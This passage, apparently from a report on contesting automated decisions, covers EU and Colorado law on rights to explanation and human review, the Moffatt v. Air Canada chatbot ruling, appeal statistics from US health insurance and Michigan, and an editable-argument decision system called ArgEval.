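Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data, varying only reasonable or arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All are about equally accurate, but 60 would refuse this applicant and 40 would accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat 40% as a lower bound on the chance that a model trained this way is wrong about her.

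The split between the models doesn't establish that an applicant the bank has refused should get the loan. If refusal is the right answer, the 40 accepting models are wrong and the bank happened to use a correct one. But the split does show that her result depended on a choice the bank had no good reason to make, which justifies a fresh review by a person. The benefits office could run a rough equivalent by asking the assistant for 20 separate drafts on one claim. If 12 drafts refuse the claim and eight grant it, the caseworker should know that the drafts disagree.

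The argument is theoretical and concerns models that predict a hidden fact from a fixed list of data. Entitlement to a benefit is often simpler, because the true facts and the rules settle the answer. Explanations may also be more useful in practice than the proofs suggest. "You would have qualified with ten more months of residence" proves nothing, but it shows the claimant that the office counted only 14 of the required 24 months, so she knows to send her old lease.

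The argument also assumes that the organisation wants to decide correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that interests often conflict, and leave open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate. An insurer that saves money on every refusal has less reason to welcome new evidence than a bank that would profit from a good loan.

### What European law gives the person affected

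Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so a claimant's right to contest a fully automated benefits decision would probably depend on national law.

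The word "solely" is a larger obstacle for her. A caseworker signs every refusal, so the office will argue that a person made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The claimant might argue the same about drafts that caseworkers approve after 40 seconds, but she would have to persuade a court that the comparison holds.

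Where Article 22 applies, the person can also demand an explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, gave her information suggesting that her credit was good, and explained only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

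The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Freiesleben and colleagues consider inadequate by itself, but a separate part of the right of access lets her check whether the data are correct.

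Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, explains that a company must give information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general bar on access to trade secrets.

The ruling gives people a substantial right, but the case shows that enforcing it can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed her a better explanation. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, and the case then returned to Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, and someone facing eviction could not wait.

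Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. It applies to the uses in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't oblige the deployer to reconsider the decision, so she would need another law to appeal it.

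It is unclear when this right begins. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, so it arguably already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the rules that classify them apply. A claimant would be safer planning on December 2027. The exemption for older systems could delay the right further for an assistant that the office already uses.

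### Colorado's right to human review

A new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), comes closer to a right of appeal. It lets a person ask for "meaningful human review" of an unfavourable decision that an automated system materially influenced, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". An auditor can test most of this, for example by checking whether reviewers open the files containing the primary evidence.

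The organisation must also describe the decision and the system's role within 30 days of an unfavourable outcome, and tell the person how to correct wrong data. It doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The claimant could therefore have the 14 months corrected to 26, but couldn't require the organisation to change a score that rated her as a likely fraudster.

The right to review has serious limits. It applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act neither defines that phrase nor sets a deadline for completing a review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the violation. Many healthcare organisations and insurers are largely exempt. The act covers public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so people could dispute whether a city office counts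 as one.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that Colorado never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The older act would have required impact assessments, but the new one does not, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, and the attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding. Businesses can't rely on it, and people who seek a review may have little enforcement to back their request.

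A lawsuit by the AI company xAI makes the law's start date somewhat uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay it. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was already suspended, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the deadline.

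### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

Even without a special AI law, people can sometimes hold an organisation to what its software told them. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

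Moffatt paid full price to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer linked to the correct policy.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

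Rivers also rejected the argument about the link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one page of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. The airline also cited its contract terms but never supplied them.

Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on its answer. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Human reviewers make mistakes too. Rivers seems to have made two errors of C$10 each, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced outbound fare, which together left the damages C$20 too low.

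Blanchard and colleagues take the case as a sign that disclosing possible errors gives an organisation only limited protection. The case supports this indirectly, because the dispute concerned a link to the right answer, not a warning about wrong ones. The decision also doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

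Moffatt had also seen the chatbot's answer on screen, and a screenshot of it was the central evidence. Most people affected by a decision lack this advantage. A benefits claimant, for example, never sees the assistant's draft, so she depends on the office to keep its logs.

### What appeal figures can show

Appeals are an unreliable measure of how often decisions are wrong, because few people appeal and those who do are unlikely to be typical. Some of the best figures come from health insurance in the United States. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, has analysed claims under plans sold on the federal marketplace and requests for advance approval of treatment under private Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older and disabled people. The table shows KFF's figures for 2023 alongside the allegations in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth.

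| Source | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 denials |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marketplace plans (KFF) | Under 1% | 44% | Under 5 |
| Medicare Advantage (KFF) | 11.7% | 81.7% | About 96 |
| UnitedHealth lawsuit (alleged) | About 0.2% | Over 90% | About 2 |

Out of 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients appealed about 117 and won about 96. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of those was wrong, to 97.9%, if all of them were. The 81.7% success rate of appeals doesn't narrow this range, because people with strong cases, or with doctors willing to help, may be much more likely to appeal. Some of the reversed denials may also have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, if the insurer received key documents only on appeal.

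KFF's figures cover denials of every kind and don't show how many involved AI. Families of UnitedHealth patients filed the lawsuit in 2023. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital and is not a language model. The families allege that the company used it in place of doctors' judgement and that it has a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and denies that it makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge let part of the case continue, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

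Even if every number in the complaint is correct, the 90% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of all decisions that were wrong. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. Because the review included people who had never appealed, the 93% is an error rate for those cases.

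The benefits office could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims in a year, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. An independent reviewer then examines a random 200 of the 950 refusals that nobody appealed and finds 20 wrong. That suggests about 95 of the 950 were wrong, which brings the total to about 135 wrong refusals, or 13.5% of the 1,000. The people wrongly refused who never appealed would outnumber those who won on appeal by more than two to one.

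### Whether an appeal route changes results

The best-known experiments on appeal routes measure how fair people consider a decision. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about an automated loan decision. Participants considered the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the result, while human oversight made no detectable difference. In a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several kinds of appeal. None made people see the decisions as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal did.

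The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results diverge, and neither measured how many wrong decisions an appeal corrects. An appeal route could make people feel better without helping them. If the reviewer simply confirms the first decision with a polite letter, some claimants may accept a wrong refusal more readily than they would without a review.

The office could test outcomes directly by randomly sending refused claimants one of two letters. Both would meet the legal requirements, but only one would list every fact and date behind the decision. An independent reviewer would then re-examine a sample of refusals from each group, whether or not the claimant appealed. The better letter is the one that leads the office to correct a larger share of its wrong refusals. Counting appeals would not be enough, because a letter could double the number by encouraging people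 who were rightly refused to appeal.

### Following one claimant through an appeal

An appeal by the claimant with 26 months of residence can fail at five points. Her letter might not mention the assistant or the right to appeal. It might say only that she does "not meet the residence requirement", which gives her nothing specific to dispute. If it instead says "we counted 14 months, from the date on your current lease", she can see the mistake and send the earlier lease.

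Her appeal then has to reach someone who did not make the decision and can reverse it. Like an expert who reviews sampled decisions, that person should start from the file and work out the length of residence from the leases before looking at the draft or the refusal. A new draft from the same assistant would not be an independent review.

The timing of an appeal decision matters as much as the result. If an applicant's landlord can evict her in 30 days, a correct decision after 60 days may come too late. The office could pay provisional support during the appeal, though it would sometimes have to recover money from people who lose.

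When the claimant wins her appeal, the office learns that the assistant can mistake a new lease for a recent move to the city. Other claimants who moved flats within the city have probably received the same refusal, and many will not have appealed. The office should search for them, correct their claims and tell the provider about the error. An auditor can check each of these steps.

| What to test | How to test it | A sign of failure |
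|---|---|---|
| Notice | Ask 30 refused claimants whether they know that software was involved and how to appeal | Most do not |
| Specific reasons | Give volunteers the true facts of a closed claim and a refusal letter based on one wrong fact | They cannot identify the wrong fact |
| Independent review | Give reviewers closed claims with known errors, half with the draft attached | They find fewer errors when they see the draft |
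| Deadline | Measure the time from appeal to payment, including the slowest tenth of cases | The average is ten days, but one person in ten waits over 60 |
| Correction of like cases | Choose ten successful appeals and search for other claims with the same error | The office corrected only the people who appealed |

An office with few appeals should start with the first two tests, because claimants may not know that they can appeal or what to dispute.

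### Systems with reasoning that people can edit

Correcting similar cases would be easier if the office could find the faulty step in the assistant's reasoning and change it once. An ordinary language model does not allow this, and the reasons it writes may not describe how it reached its answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) proposes ArgEval, a system that separates the reasoning from the model. A language model reads the official guidelines and lists arguments for and against each possible decision. It gives each argument a weight from 0 to 1 and a condition for applying it. For each case, the model extracts the facts, the software removes arguments that don't apply, and a fixed formula combines the rest.

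Suppose the benefits office must decide whether two people live as one household. The starting score is 0.5, and a higher final score means yes. They share a bank account, which supports yes with a weight of 0.6, and they have separate leases, which counts against it with 0.3. With one argument on each side, the formula works as follows:

- If support is stronger, score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − opposition).
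- If opposition is stronger, score = 0.5 − 0.5 × (opposition − support).

The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, so the system treats them as one household. If the claimant proves that they closed the account last year, the first argument no longer counts and the score falls to 0.35, which corrects that one case. If the office finds that many relatives share an account just to pay bills, it can lower the weight from 0.6 to 0.2. The score for all such claims then falls to 0.45, which also helps claimants who never appealed. Dejl and colleagues call the first change local contestation and the second global contestation.

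The researchers tested global contestation on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using 360 artificial patients and nine treatments. For one patient, the system wrongly preferred a high dose of radiotherapy and recommended unsuitable surgery. They adjusted some weights and clarified two descriptions so that the system would recognise when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. These edits, prompted by one patient's case, raised agreement with the reference answers across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%.

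This shows that a correction can carry over to other cases, but the test made that easy. The patients differed in only five characteristics, and a third of them had a tumour in the same part of the brain as the one that prompted the edits. Dejl and colleagues deliberately picked a version of the system with moderate results, and the edits brought it only to the level the same language model reached when asked directly. They also made the edits themselves. No doctor or patient tried to find and correct an error, and user studies are left to future work.

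Showing the arguments doesn't expose every mistake, either. The surgery error arose when the language model extracted facts from the patient's description, before the formula was applied. An assistant that wrongly extracted "14 months" from a lease would make the same kind of error, and a claimant would need to see the extracted facts as well as the arguments to catch it.

A wrong edit can affect many claims besides the one that prompted it. If an official lowers the weight given to shared bank accounts after one sympathetic appeal, the office may start paying people who do live as one household. If he raises it after one case of fraud, people who did nothing wrong may lose support without knowing anything has changed. Before adopting an edit, the office should test it on closed claims and have a second official examine every decision it reverses.
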